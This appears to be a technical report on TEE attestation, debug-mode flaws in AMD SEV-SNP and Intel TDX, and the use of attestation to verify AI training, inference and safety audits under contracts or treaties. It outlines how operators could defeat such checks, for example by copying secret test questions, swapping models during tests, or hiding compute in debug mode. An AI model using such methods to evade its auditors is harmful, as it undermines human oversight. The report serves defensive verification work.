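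Another drawback of the scheme is that the verifier has to keep the signing key available to sign new enclaves on demand, because SGX requires a developer's signature for each measurement. The Taiko theft showed how much damage a leaked key of this kind can do. SinClave keeps the key in a verifier that runs in an enclave.

Gregor and colleagues built and tested their approach only for SGX, but they write that SEV and TDX have a similar weakness and that the approach could extend to confidential virtual machines. The problem has since come up in Confidential Containers. Feldman-Fitzthum's *Confidential Containers and the Pitfalls of Runtime Attestation* describes "Evidence Factory" attacks, in which an attacker gains extra privileges inside a virtual machine and misuses its attestation evidence. The evidence is useful to the attacker because many machines share the same general-purpose image.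 A hash of the configuration narrows what the evidence can prove, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over a correctly configured machine.

### What should a measurement match?

If the operator supplies the reference value for a measurement, a match shows only that the operator is running the image they named. A value signed by the developer is better, but the developer may have signed a build that includes a remote shell.

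Cloud providers often supply reference values for their own software. Pey and colleagues reviewed a system in which Intel's service downloads values signed by Google. They warn that an insider who altered the stored values could get modified firmware accepted, and they suggest requiring several people to approve each change. Google Cloud also evaluates evidence against internal security policies, so customers who rely on the result are trusting Google's judgment as well as the hardware's signature.

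Published source code lets outsiders look for remote shells, test passwords and excessive logging. But the TEE measures the compiled program, not its source, and two people who compile the same source often get different files. The compiler may insert the date, or the build tools may pack files in a different order, and either changes the measurement.

A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer fixes the versions of the tools and the build settings, and removes dates and other accidental variation, so that anyone who follows the same instructions gets the same file. An outside reviewer can then build the company's program and confirm that its measurement is 9f3a…c2. The reviewer has to check the build settings as well as the source, because the release and a development build with a remote shell may differ in only one setting.

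Reproducible builds do not stop a developer from preparing a special build for one customer and giving that customer its hash. A public log makes this harder to hide. The developer adds the hash of every release to the log, which anyone can read and which allows additions but no deletions. The relying party accepts a measurement only with proof that it is in the log. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million releases.

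The log's operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the signed summaries they receive. Being on the list does not make a build safe. If developers log their debug images too, each entry has to be marked as debug or production, and the policy has to accept only production images.

Customers can rarely apply all of this to the whole machine. Commercial clouds often include proprietary firmware in a confidential virtual machine, and outsiders cannot rebuild that firmware from source. Customers can compare its hash only with the provider's own value, so they have to trust the provider that the firmware contains no remote access of its own.

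## Can debug mode be switched on after attestation has succeeded?

Debug mode can be switched on after attestation has succeeded if a flaw lets the host change either the stored debug setting or the firmware that enforces it. An attestation report describes a machine at the moment the hardware signs the report, but the debug setting matters for as long as the program runs. On SEV-SNP, the firmware checks the guest's policy each time the host tries to use a debugging command to read or write the guest's memory. A relying party may check the policy only once, so the stored policy has to stay protected until the guest ends.

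Suppose the company's key server has made every check described earlier, including the debug check, and released the model's key to a production guest. If the operator can then change the stored policy, AMD's debugging commands will work on that guest and the operator can read the key, even though the report was accurate and the verifier made no mistake.

Researchers have found flaws of this sort in both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The attacks require control of the host's software. A cloud provider always has that control, and a TEE is supposed to protect against it.

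### Outdated firmware on first-generation SEV

The oldest result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019), which analysed the first generation of SEV on AMD's Epyc Naples processors. A guest's owner could already forbid debugging in the guest's policy, which firmware on the security processor enforced.

The security processor accepted any firmware that AMD had signed, including old versions with known flaws. AMD had fixed a flaw in how the firmware checked signatures, but an operator could install a version from before the fix and exploit the flaw to run altered firmware. Buhren and colleagues installed firmware that ignored the debug policy, which gave the host access to guests' memory through the ordinary debugging interface without any change to the policy itself.

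A guest's owner had no way to detect the old firmware. Each chip's identity key was derived only from a secret in its fuses, so the key stayed valid for the chip's whole life, whatever firmware it ran. Owners could require a minimum version of the firmware's interface, but the firmware reported that version, and altered firmware could report any number.

AMD told the researchers that it could revoke the key that authenticated the firmware. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that it had done so. Revocation would not have been enough anyway, because a chip key that someone had already extracted would have remained valid. They proposed deriving the chip's key from the firmware versions as well as the secret. Slightly simplified, the chip would compute

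$$K = F(\text{chip secret},\ \text{firmware versions})$$

where *F* is a one-way function. Only the first code to run, which is built into the chip, would have access to the original secret. Later software would receive a value that already depended on its version, so old firmware could not compute the key that belongs to new firmware.

SEV-SNP has a similar safeguard. Its signing key depends on the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse outdated firmware. SEV-SNP also added a table to stop the host from overwriting a guest's memory, but the more recent attacks on AMD's processors defeat it.

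### RMPocalypse

SEV-SNP keeps each guest's policy and measurement in a page of ordinary memory called the guest context page. The security processor encrypts this page with a key that only it holds, but it does not check whether anyone has altered the encrypted data. The reverse map table (RMP), which records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory, prevents the host from altering it.

The RMP needs 16 bytes for each page, or about 0.4% of the machine's memory, which is too much to store on the chip. It therefore sits in ordinary memory, where its own entries protect it from the host. This protection works only once the table is complete, so some other mechanism has to block the host while the security processor is setting it up.

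*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that this temporary protection had a gap. A malicious host could gain control of the whole table by corrupting a single entry during setup. It could then launch a customer's guest normally, wait for the guest to pass attestation, and alter its context page.

The host cannot choose the new policy, because it does not have the key to the page. But the debug setting is a single bit, and a random change to the encrypted data has an even chance of flipping it. The probability of success within *n* attempts is

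$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{2^n}$$

which is 99.9% for ten attempts. A failed attempt took about 0.7 milliseconds and a successful one about 0.9, so nine failures followed by a success take 7.2 milliseconds. Twenty attempts take at most 14.2 milliseconds and succeed with a probability of 99.9999%. The guest keeps running throughout.

Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. They measured the times on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 server processor, with the latest firmware of February 2025. Besides enabling debug mode, they injected code into a guest and returned its registers to an earlier state.

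AMD reproduced the problem, traced it to a race condition during setup and released mitigations, according to *security center* (2025), a list of security notices from the server maker MiTAC Computing. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-0033 and gives TurinPI 1.0.0.6 as the unaffected firmware for the EPYC 9005 series, which includes the tested processor.

AMD's description in that database mentions only a possible loss of memory integrity. A host that enables debug mode can read the guest's memory as well as change it, so the description understates the danger to anyone with secrets to protect.

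### Fabricked and BREAKFAST

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde reached the same context page in a different way. The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. A malicious host could change the routing on this network so that the security processor's initial entries for the RMP never reached memory. Setup appeared to succeed, but the host controlled the RMP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the disclosure to April 2026.

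The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, but not physical access. AMD treats both the hypervisor and this firmware as untrusted, and a large cloud provider may well design its own motherboards.

In 1,006 trials on an EPYC 9135, enabling debug mode took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The mean number of attempts was 1.97, close to the two expected if each attempt has an even chance of success, and the longest trial needed 21. The guest cannot detect failed attempts, so the host can keep trying until one succeeds.

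Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack only on Zen 5. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they did not try it on rented cloud machines, partly because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* confirms that the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, affects some Zen 5 products. It attributes the flaw to the security processor's firmware failing to verify a lock, and directs customers to their equipment makers for BIOS updates.

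The missing check is one of two causes that Schlüter and colleagues identify. The other is that Infinity Fabric applied routing rules meant for devices to the security processor's memory accesses. They could not tell whether correcting this would require new hardware, but they think a firmware fix can still stop Fabricked if it makes sure the routing is locked and then rebuilds the security processor's map of memory.

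A related attack suggests that fixing one routing flaw may leave others. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde used the security processor's high privileges to change settings that the host could not change directly. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, they enabled debug mode and forged reports with 100% accuracy, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. AMD acknowledged the findings and assigned them CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. Giersfeld and colleagues describe their proposed fixes for the individual flaws as stop-gaps and argue for broader changes to the design. Firmware that fixes Fabricked may therefore still be vulnerable to BREAKFAST.

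### A migration that opened an Intel machine to debugging

Version 1.5 of the TDX module introduced live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another computer with only a short pause. Cloud providers use migration to repair hardware and update software without shutting down their customers' machines. Live migration and support for nested virtual machines together added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Swidowski and colleagues reviewed the new version for Google, in collaboration with Intel, and found five vulnerabilities. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, let a host take over a trust domain completely.

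In the scenario described, an honest host starts a trust domain with debugging off and migration allowed. The customer verifies the attestation report and sends the trust domain confidential data. The trust domain then begins migrating to a second host, which an attacker controls.

TDX does not allow a trust domain to be both migratable and debuggable. The TDX module enforced this rule when it imported the trust domain's settings, but the receiving host could change them before the import was complete, and the module did not check them again. The host could then make the incoming trust domain debuggable, obtain the key that protected its data in transit, and use that key to decrypt the trust domain's entire memory.

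The attacker needs only one computer, because the same host can act as both sender and receiver. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the flaw this way. An operator could therefore attack a customer's virtual machine without moving it off the server.

The flaw affects only trust domains that allow migration. Intel (2026) lists module versions up to 1.5.20 or 2.0.12 as affected, depending on the processor. The fix is in versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 on some platforms and 2.0.14 on others. In these versions, starting an import puts the trust domain into a new state that stops the host from changing its settings through the normal creation process. Intel distributed the updates between September and December 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 10 February 2026. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its customers.

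Intel rates the flaw 7.9 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 8.4 on version 4.0. AMD rates Fabricked only 5.9 on version 4.0, even though a successful attacker also gains full access to the guest's memory. This is partly because AMD's score includes no loss of confidentiality, while Intel's includes a high one. Customers who use these scores to decide which machines to update first could give Fabricked too low a priority.

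### Would a fresh report reveal the change?

The company might ask the guest for another report every few minutes. On SEV-SNP, the security processor stores the policy in the context page, so a report produced while the altered policy is in place should show that debugging is allowed.

But the guest's request must pass through the host to reach the security processor, and the host can put the old policy back before forwarding the request. Schlüter and Shinde note that an attacker can always restore the context page after the attack. The table gives a made-up example.

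| Time | Event | Stored debug setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The company accepts a report and releases the model's key | off |
| 10:05 | The operator changes the policy | on |
| 10:06 | The operator copies the key from the guest's memory | on |
| 10:10 | The guest requests a new report, and the host restores the policy before forwarding the request | off |

The report from 10:10 has a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurement, and it correctly shows that debugging is off. The company would have no reason to reject it, although the operator already has the key.

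Requesting reports more often, or at random times, does not solve the problem, because the host handles every request. If the company requested a report every second and the operator had to repeat the whole Fabricked attack after each one, the repeats would take up about 0.16% of the time, at an average of 1.59 milliseconds each. Debug mode could be on for most of the rest.

Schlüter and colleagues write that changes after attestation are impossible to detect, but they assume that the guest attests only once. A fresh report is worth having because it could catch an operator who forgot to restore the policy or did not notice the request. However, a good result does not show that debug mode stayed off between the two reports.

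A field that recorded whether debugging had *ever* been on would be more useful, if the host could not reset it. Storing it in the context page would not be enough, because the host could overwrite it along with the policy. The security processor would have to keep the record in its own memory or check the page for alterations. Until such a field exists, a verifier that translates an SEV-SNP report into the standard value "disabled since boot" relies on the firmware's protection of the context page.

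With the TDX flaw, the host can copy the data and abandon the migration without having to restore anything, and the original trust domain then continues with its original settings. A new report from that trust domain would correctly show debugging as off. The debuggable copy would not reveal the attack either. A side effect of the attack leaves it without virtual processors, so it cannot run or request a report.

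### Minimum versions and a ban on migration

Repeated attestation does help when the company's requirements have changed since the last check. A trust domain with module 1.5.20 might have passed in early 2025, when nobody outside the review knew of the flaw. Intel responds to serious flaws with a process called TCB recovery. Afterward, attestation shows that machines with the old software are less secure. If the company then requires the repaired version, the same trust domain will fail its next check, and the company can stop sending it data and replace any keys it holds.

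Requiring a minimum security version number is the best protection against a known flaw. The company no longer has to look for traces of an attack, because the attack does not work on the machines it accepts. But the minimum has to be right for each processor. If the company only required TDX module 1.5.24 or higher, it would accept 2.0.12, which has the flaw. The verifier also needs Intel's data on which security version numbers include the repair.

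AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which covers a separate flaw, lists a "Platform Info Bit" beside the repaired firmware versions. This suggests that verifiers should check that bit as well as the firmware version, at least for that repair.

Minimum firmware versions don't protect against flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed. Schlüter and Shinde reported RMPocalypse to AMD on 3 February 2025, and the public learned of it in October. About eight months passed between the report of Fabricked in August 2025 and its disclosure. Before a fix was available, an operator who discovered either flaw independently could have used it on a server with the newest firmware, and no minimum version would have excluded that server. Keeping a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix still makes sense, because it stops other attackers from learning about it.

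Refusing migration protects a trust domain from CVE-2025-30513 even if the module is out of date. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers, until the fix is fully deployed, to check in the attestation report that migration is disabled. The report's attributes include a migration flag and a debug flag, so the company's key server can require both to be off.

The drawback is that the provider can no longer move the machine while it runs. For maintenance, the company would have to start a second trust domain, attest it, release the key to it and shut down the first. This is easy for a service that answers separate queries, but a long calculation would need to save its progress and resume on the new machine.

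Customers who do need migration should examine the policy that controls it. Before a move, a protected helper machine on each side checks the platforms against this policy, which lists the acceptable attributes and security version numbers. A lax policy could let a trust domain move from a patched host to a vulnerable one. The customer could not detect this from the original attestation report, which describes the first host.

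Refusing migration would not have stopped RMPocalypse, Fabricked or BREAKFAST, which attack a guest on the computer where it is running. The company depends on AMD's fixes for protection against those attacks. It can also limit the damage by giving each guest only the keys it needs and replacing them often.

### Forged reports

The three recent attacks on SEV-SNP can also make a report false from the start. A host that can overwrite the context page can substitute the measurement of another program. Schlüter and colleagues started an altered virtual machine and, in every attempt, obtained a report with the measurement of the unaltered one.

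In the debug attacks, the company's own program receives the secret and the operator reads it afterwards. With a forged measurement, the secret can go straight to a program the operator wrote. The operator then doesn't need debug mode, so checking the debug setting will not help.

Someone who has extracted a signing key can forge a report without any TEE. Buhren and colleagues extracted the keys of three first-generation SEV processors. With one of these keys, a provider could pretend to offer SEV on a machine that lacked it. The provider could then read customers' data and charge them extra for the protection. It could also save memory by storing identical pages from different guests only once, which encryption normally prevents.

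An extracted key also endangered customers on other machines. If a guest's policy allowed migration, an attacker could use the key to pose as a genuine destination, receive the guest's memory and decrypt it, even if the firmware on the guest's own host had no flaws. Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only if the key is tied to that version, as it is on SEV-SNP. Otherwise the manufacturer has to revoke the key.

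### Test circuits inside the chip

Processors also contain circuits that the manufacturer uses to test and debug the chip itself. In November 2021, Intel disclosed CVE-2021-0146, a flaw that allowed someone with physical access to activate test or debug logic on some Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors while they were running. The debug bit in an SGX report does not record whether someone has activated this logic, so a verifier that requires the bit to be 0 could accept an enclave on a chip whose test or debug logic is active.

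The attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX described above work through software, so they fall within the protection that AMD and Intel promise. Attacks that need physical access usually don't. AMD says this of the separate firmware flaw mentioned above, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, but it still released mitigations as an additional layer of defence.

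## What does this mean for verifying AI training and inference?

In the examples so far, a company has used attestation to keep a secret from a server's operator. Auditors and governments would like to use it to check what AI developers say about their own models. A developer might claim that its customers are talking to the model that passed a safety test, or that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. If the hardware signs evidence for such a claim, outsiders can check it without receiving the model or the data. But the developer making the claim often runs the hardware, and so could switch on debug mode.

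### Four claims about AI

| Claim | What an operator can do with read access | What an operator can do with write access |
|---|---|---|
| A named model answered a request | see the prompt and the weights, and copy any key that signs answers | swap the weights after the program has hashed them, or edit the answer |
| A training run used named code and data | see the data and the unfinished model, and sign a false record with a copied key | replace data after the program has hashed them, or alter the weights during the run |
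| A run used a stated amount of computation | sign a lower total with a copied key | reset the running count |
| A safety test ran as stated | copy the secret questions and train the model on them | change the score, or substitute a safer model for the test |

To prove which model answered a request, a developer needs more than a measurement of the code. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends a general-purpose program that can load any encrypted model, so many models can run under the same measurement. The program therefore has to hash the weights (the numbers a model has learned) after loading them and include that hash in the evidence.

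Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this with a new hardware attestation for every answer. Each one covers

$$H(\text{model}) \,\|\, \text{prompt} \,\|\, \text{answer} \,\|\, \text{audit result}$$

This gives some protection against an operator who can only read memory. An operator who copies the program's private key can sign a cheaper model's answers outside the TEE but cannot get a hardware attestation for them, because only a program running in the TEE can obtain one with the right measurement. An operator with write access can still defeat the scheme by changing the weights after the program has hashed them.

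Claims about the amount of computation are harder to support. Performance counters could help measure how much work a GPU does, but NVIDIA disables them in protected mode. A verifier then has to work out the total from the software's own records or from how long the chips ran. Valid attestation reports from 10,000 chips also do not show that the developer has no other chips.

If a developer uses read access to obtain the secret questions in an auditor's safety test, the auditor has to write new ones, because repeating the test in production mode doesn't make the old questions secret again.

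### When the operator makes the claim

A cloud customer can protect itself by withholding a key until attestation succeeds. An auditor can withhold only its approval and its test questions, because the developer already has the model. SGX protects stored secrets by using separate keys for debug and production, but this doesn't help the auditor, because the secrets belong to the developer.

An auditor also has a harder time interpreting a debug flag than a cloud customer does. If the customer asked for a production machine and finds debug mode on, the host has done something the customer did not want. But a developer being audited may have turned it on to find slow code. That explanation will often be true, and a dishonest developer can give it too.

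The developer chooses the software as well, so the auditor needs reference measurements from its own review of that software, ideally using a reproducible build. The developer also decides which machines to present, so it could attest one cluster and train a second model on another. It has physical access to all the machines, and chip vendors generally don't promise protection against physical attacks.

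A treaty between rival states raises a further problem, because attestation normally depends on trusting the chip manufacturer. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a government that coordinates its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI developers against the inspectors. A manufacturer working for that government could build chips that report debug mode as off even when it is on, and sign the reports with genuine keys.

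Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially dangerous models may want to keep the weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot access them directly. One debug session on the training machines would then be enough to expose the weights to the owner's staff.

### Prototypes and design guides

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of attested safety tests. An auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to a TEE, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test code or the model from interfering with the rest of the program. It then publishes the result in a public log with an attestation covering hashes of the model, the code and the questions. When a user later sends a prompt, the answer comes with evidence that it was produced by the model that received that result.

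The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, in an AWS Nitro enclave without a GPU. To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues quantised it, storing each weight with fewer bits. They then sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Nitro enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
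| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times over GPU inference, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave. They expect a production system on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times.

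The GPU ran the model without quantisation and with a different context size, which may explain its higher score. The protocol lets a developer prove that a quantised model came from a particular original, so the auditor can test the quantised model. The auditor still has to judge whether the result is good enough evidence about the original, especially if the two models behave differently on dangerous requests.

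In this protocol, a third party checks an enclave by comparing its measurements with those of trusted images and verifying the signature. On Nitro these two steps are enough to reject an enclave in debug mode, because debug mode sets the measurements to zero. Schnabl and colleagues write that the protocol is also compatible with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. On those platforms a machine in debug mode would pass the same two steps, so anyone who adapts the protocol has to add a debug check. The public log should also record the debug setting, so that people who read an audit result years later can check it.

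Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the model's owner, the user and the service provider may each be a threat to the others, and they list debug mode among the risks that a badly built system introduces. They say that if a debug enclave can decrypt the model's weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside a TEE as well. This is plausible, because a key server that releases keys to debug enclaves may not be checking much else, as with a Nitro policy that accepts the all-zero measurement. They also warn developers to disable debugging and monitoring on the AI chips. Using NVIDIA's devtools mode would go against that advice, because it leaves the performance counters on.

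The guide covers only inference. Training adds problems that do not arise with a single enclave. Thousands of chips exchange data for weeks, and one machine in debug mode could pass altered results to the others.

### How private inference services exclude debug access

Apple, Meta and Google already offer AI services that process phone users' data on protected servers. Apple has said since 2024 that the servers of its Private Cloud Compute have no remote shell and cannot enter developer mode. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's because outsiders can inspect the exact software environment.

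Google takes a similar approach to access. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists "zero shell access" among the protections on the platform for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says nobody can get administrative access to the programs running there.

Engineers running a service without a shell still need some way to investigate failures. They often use crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory from the moment it failed and can contain whatever data it was processing. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), NCC Group's review of Google's system, reports that the servers remove user data from crash dumps as far as possible, and that access to the dumps has further safeguards, such as requiring more than one person. The dumps give engineers some of the information they would want from debug mode without giving them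 access to a running program.

Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on the review. They concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data, and they rated a weakness that might let someone identify users through timing as having low exploitability. Their scope excluded the part of the system based on AMD SEV-SNP, so the review does not show how Google checks AMD's debug bit.

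In this system, a user's phone encrypts data to a public key that Google has built into the phone's software, and Google's key store holds the private key. Before the key store decrypts anything for a server, a central Google system called Borg Prime has to check that server's attestation and issue a token. The phone does not check the attestation itself, so it could not detect if Borg Prime began to accept machines in debug mode.

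Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that Google, as an organisation, could expose users' data by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token. They consider this power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips. The system is meant to stop a rogue administrator, and the review found that it protects strongly against one. An auditor who suspected Google itself of making a false claim would need different evidence. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would help.

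In WhatsApp's Private Processing, the user's device opens an attested connection to the TEE and checks the measurements against a third party's records, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The device can therefore reject a debug machine itself, if its policy includes a rule against debug mode.

Two security companies audited the service before launch. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. NCC Group (2025) covered the places where debug access might remain, including the configuration of the confidential virtual machines and GPUs, as well as logging. It also retested Meta's fixes. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the audit, found a strong privacy posture and warned about critical dependencies.

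Trail of Bits was more critical. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that eight findings were of high severity and could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. One finding, summarized in its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), was that the attestation lacked freshness guarantees. An operator who had obtained the private key belonging to an old report could therefore keep presenting that report after switching to debug mode. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all the issues before release.

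Both companies invited the audits. Even so, each NCC Group review took at least 100 person-days, and Trail of Bits found serious problems in a system that Meta had designed for privacy. An auditor would probably need more time and get less help if the developer were unwilling.

### Can a treaty rely on attestation?

Baker and colleagues ask how states could verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They propose six layers of evidence: attestation by the chips, separate devices that tap the network between chips, separate sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

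The best argument for attestation is that it gives the most direct view of a computation. A power meter shows that a chip was busy, and an inspector has to infer the rest. With attestation, the chip could sign a certificate stating that a particular program and dataset produced a particular model. Early work includes a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

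Defenders can also point out that developers have their own reasons to adopt the technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same protections keep users' queries private and make a model's weights harder to steal. It gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. If that happens, an audit could use equipment that developers have already bought. Attestation also helps honest developers. Schnabl and colleagues note that it would reveal if a company had accidentally deployed the wrong version of a model.

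Sceptics base their case on the hardware's security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. They expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to fall short of what a treaty needs. Some flaws are permanent because they lie in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

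The flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 that let a host switch on debug mode after attestation add to these doubts. ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators applies even more strongly when the administrator works for a government.

The weight of these arguments depends on who is being verified. A company under contract to an auditor risks its reputation and legal penalties if it lies, and several employees would probably have to know about an attack on its hardware. Attestation can make lying much harder for such a company. A state that controls its chip supply can prepare an attack in secret for years, so other states would be unwise to rely on its chips' reports alone. Baker and colleagues similarly think technical verification will remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress, and they want several independent layers of verification.

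Many chips let the owner switch secure boot off, and Baker and colleagues count doing so as tampering that an inspector must be able to detect. One of their proposals is a hardware counter that can only go up, and that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware. With a similar counter for debug mode, an auditor could see how long a chip had spent in that mode, even if the operator switched debug mode off before every inspection.

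### How much could 5,000 GPUs in debug mode compute?

Suppose a developer keeps 5,000 GPUs in debug mode for 30 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the software achieves 40% of that rate on average. The total is

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

$$5{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 5.2 \times 10^{24}$$

where *N* is the number of GPUs, *r* their peak rate, *u* the utilisation and *t* the time in seconds.

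The developer may have spent the month profiling, or it may have trained a model. The auditor cannot tell which from the attestation reports, so the auditor has to count these GPUs as unverified capacity. This adds 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations to the amount of computation the developer might have used for something undeclared, without accusing the developer of having done so.

A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable guess at what happened, but an auditor setting an upper limit on the computation should use a higher figure. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. At 90%, the 5,000 GPUs could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 30 days. If a treaty required states to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, these GPUs would reach the threshold in 58 days at 40% utilisation and 26 days at 90%.

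The allowance for unverified capacity should be a number of operations rather than a percentage. A developer with 100,000 GPUs could account for 95% of them while keeping 5,000 in debug mode, and those 5,000 could complete an undeclared run above the threshold within a month.

The auditor also has to count a GPU as unverified if the virtual machine controlling it is in debug mode, even if the GPU's own report shows no problems. If one debuggable virtual machine controls a server's eight protected GPUs, the auditor adds all eight to the unverified total.

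GPUs that change mode during the month are harder to count. Suppose one passes attestation on the 1st and again on the 30th. The developer could have switched it to devtools mode on the 2nd and back on the 29th, so two good reports don't necessarily verify the days between them. The H100's signing keys may help, since the GPU creates a new one at each full reset. If both reports carry the same key, the GPU had no full reset in between, and the auditor can conclude that it stayed in protected mode, provided every change of mode requires a full reset. If the keys differ, all 29 days count as unverified unless the developer has other evidence.

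### Rules for permitted debugging

A complete ban on debug modes would be the simplest rule to check, but expensive. Suppose a developer has 20,000 GPUs and profiling would raise their utilisation from 36% to 40%. Without profiling, the developer would need about 2,200 more GPUs to do the same work, which would cost about $67 million at $30,000 each. A ban would also give developers a reason to keep some machines out of the agreement.

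An agreement could instead set a monthly budget for unverified operations, such as 10²³, or 1% of the treaty threshold in the example above. At 90% utilisation, that would cover either 42 GPUs in debug mode all month or three two-hour sessions on 5,000 GPUs (about 3.2 × 10²² operations per session).

The developer could do most of its debugging on a small cluster, which should have no connection to the main one. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator mixes compliant and malicious chips, and a malicious processor gives a compliant AI chip instructions that leave no record. They suggest that compliant chips require a certificate from every other chip in the cluster. For the same reason, machines in production mode should refuse to work with machines in debug mode.

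Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and a cluster of 42 GPUs will not reproduce them. The developer could declare a debug period for these faults in advance, naming the machines and the hours. The auditor's test questions and any production signing keys must be gone from those machines before the period begins. When it ends, the developer resets the GPUs, starts new virtual machines from approved images and attests everything again. The auditor counts the debug period as running from the last good attestation report to the next one, including any delay in restarting.

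A reset does not repair data that the developer saved during the session. If the main training run continues from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) written in debug mode, the operator may have changed that checkpoint, and later attestation will protect the altered weights just as it would the originals. The developer should go back to the last checkpoint from before the session, or let the auditor check the new one by repeating the training that produced it.

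Repeating the work does not depend on the mode of the original chips. Baker and colleagues describe how an auditor can choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on trusted machines and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor repeats *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

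If 5% of the segments are false, 60 samples give a 95% chance of detection. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 6%. A developer could exploit this by joining two different training runs at a single point. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because the same training code can give slightly different results on different hardware. A developer might also write "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier and hidden in the data, so rerunning the code would reproduce the expected result. Requiring a random order for the training data makes some of these tricks harder, and the auditor should also inspect the code, but researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

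For inference, the auditor can rerun a random sample of prompts. This could reveal that a developer had answered customers with a cheaper model, even if the developer had used debug mode to make the records look right.

An auditor who repeats the declared work will not detect undeclared work. The 5,000 GPUs might have finished a genuine job in ten days and trained something else for the next twenty. To detect this, the auditor can compare the time and electricity the declared work should need with what the machines used. Power meters outside the chips work whatever mode the chips are in, although the relationship between power and computation is complicated. The developer could also pad its declaration, for instance by claiming five runs of a job it ran once. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs and requiring them to be rare.

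Network taps can conflict with confidential computing because they record samples of the traffic between machines, which are of little use if the traffic is encrypted. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the decryption keys only to chips that the developer supervises or, if the hardware does not allow this, leaving confidential computing off in normal operation. An agreement based on network taps might therefore accept, or even require, a mode that would have to count as unverified under an agreement based on attestation.
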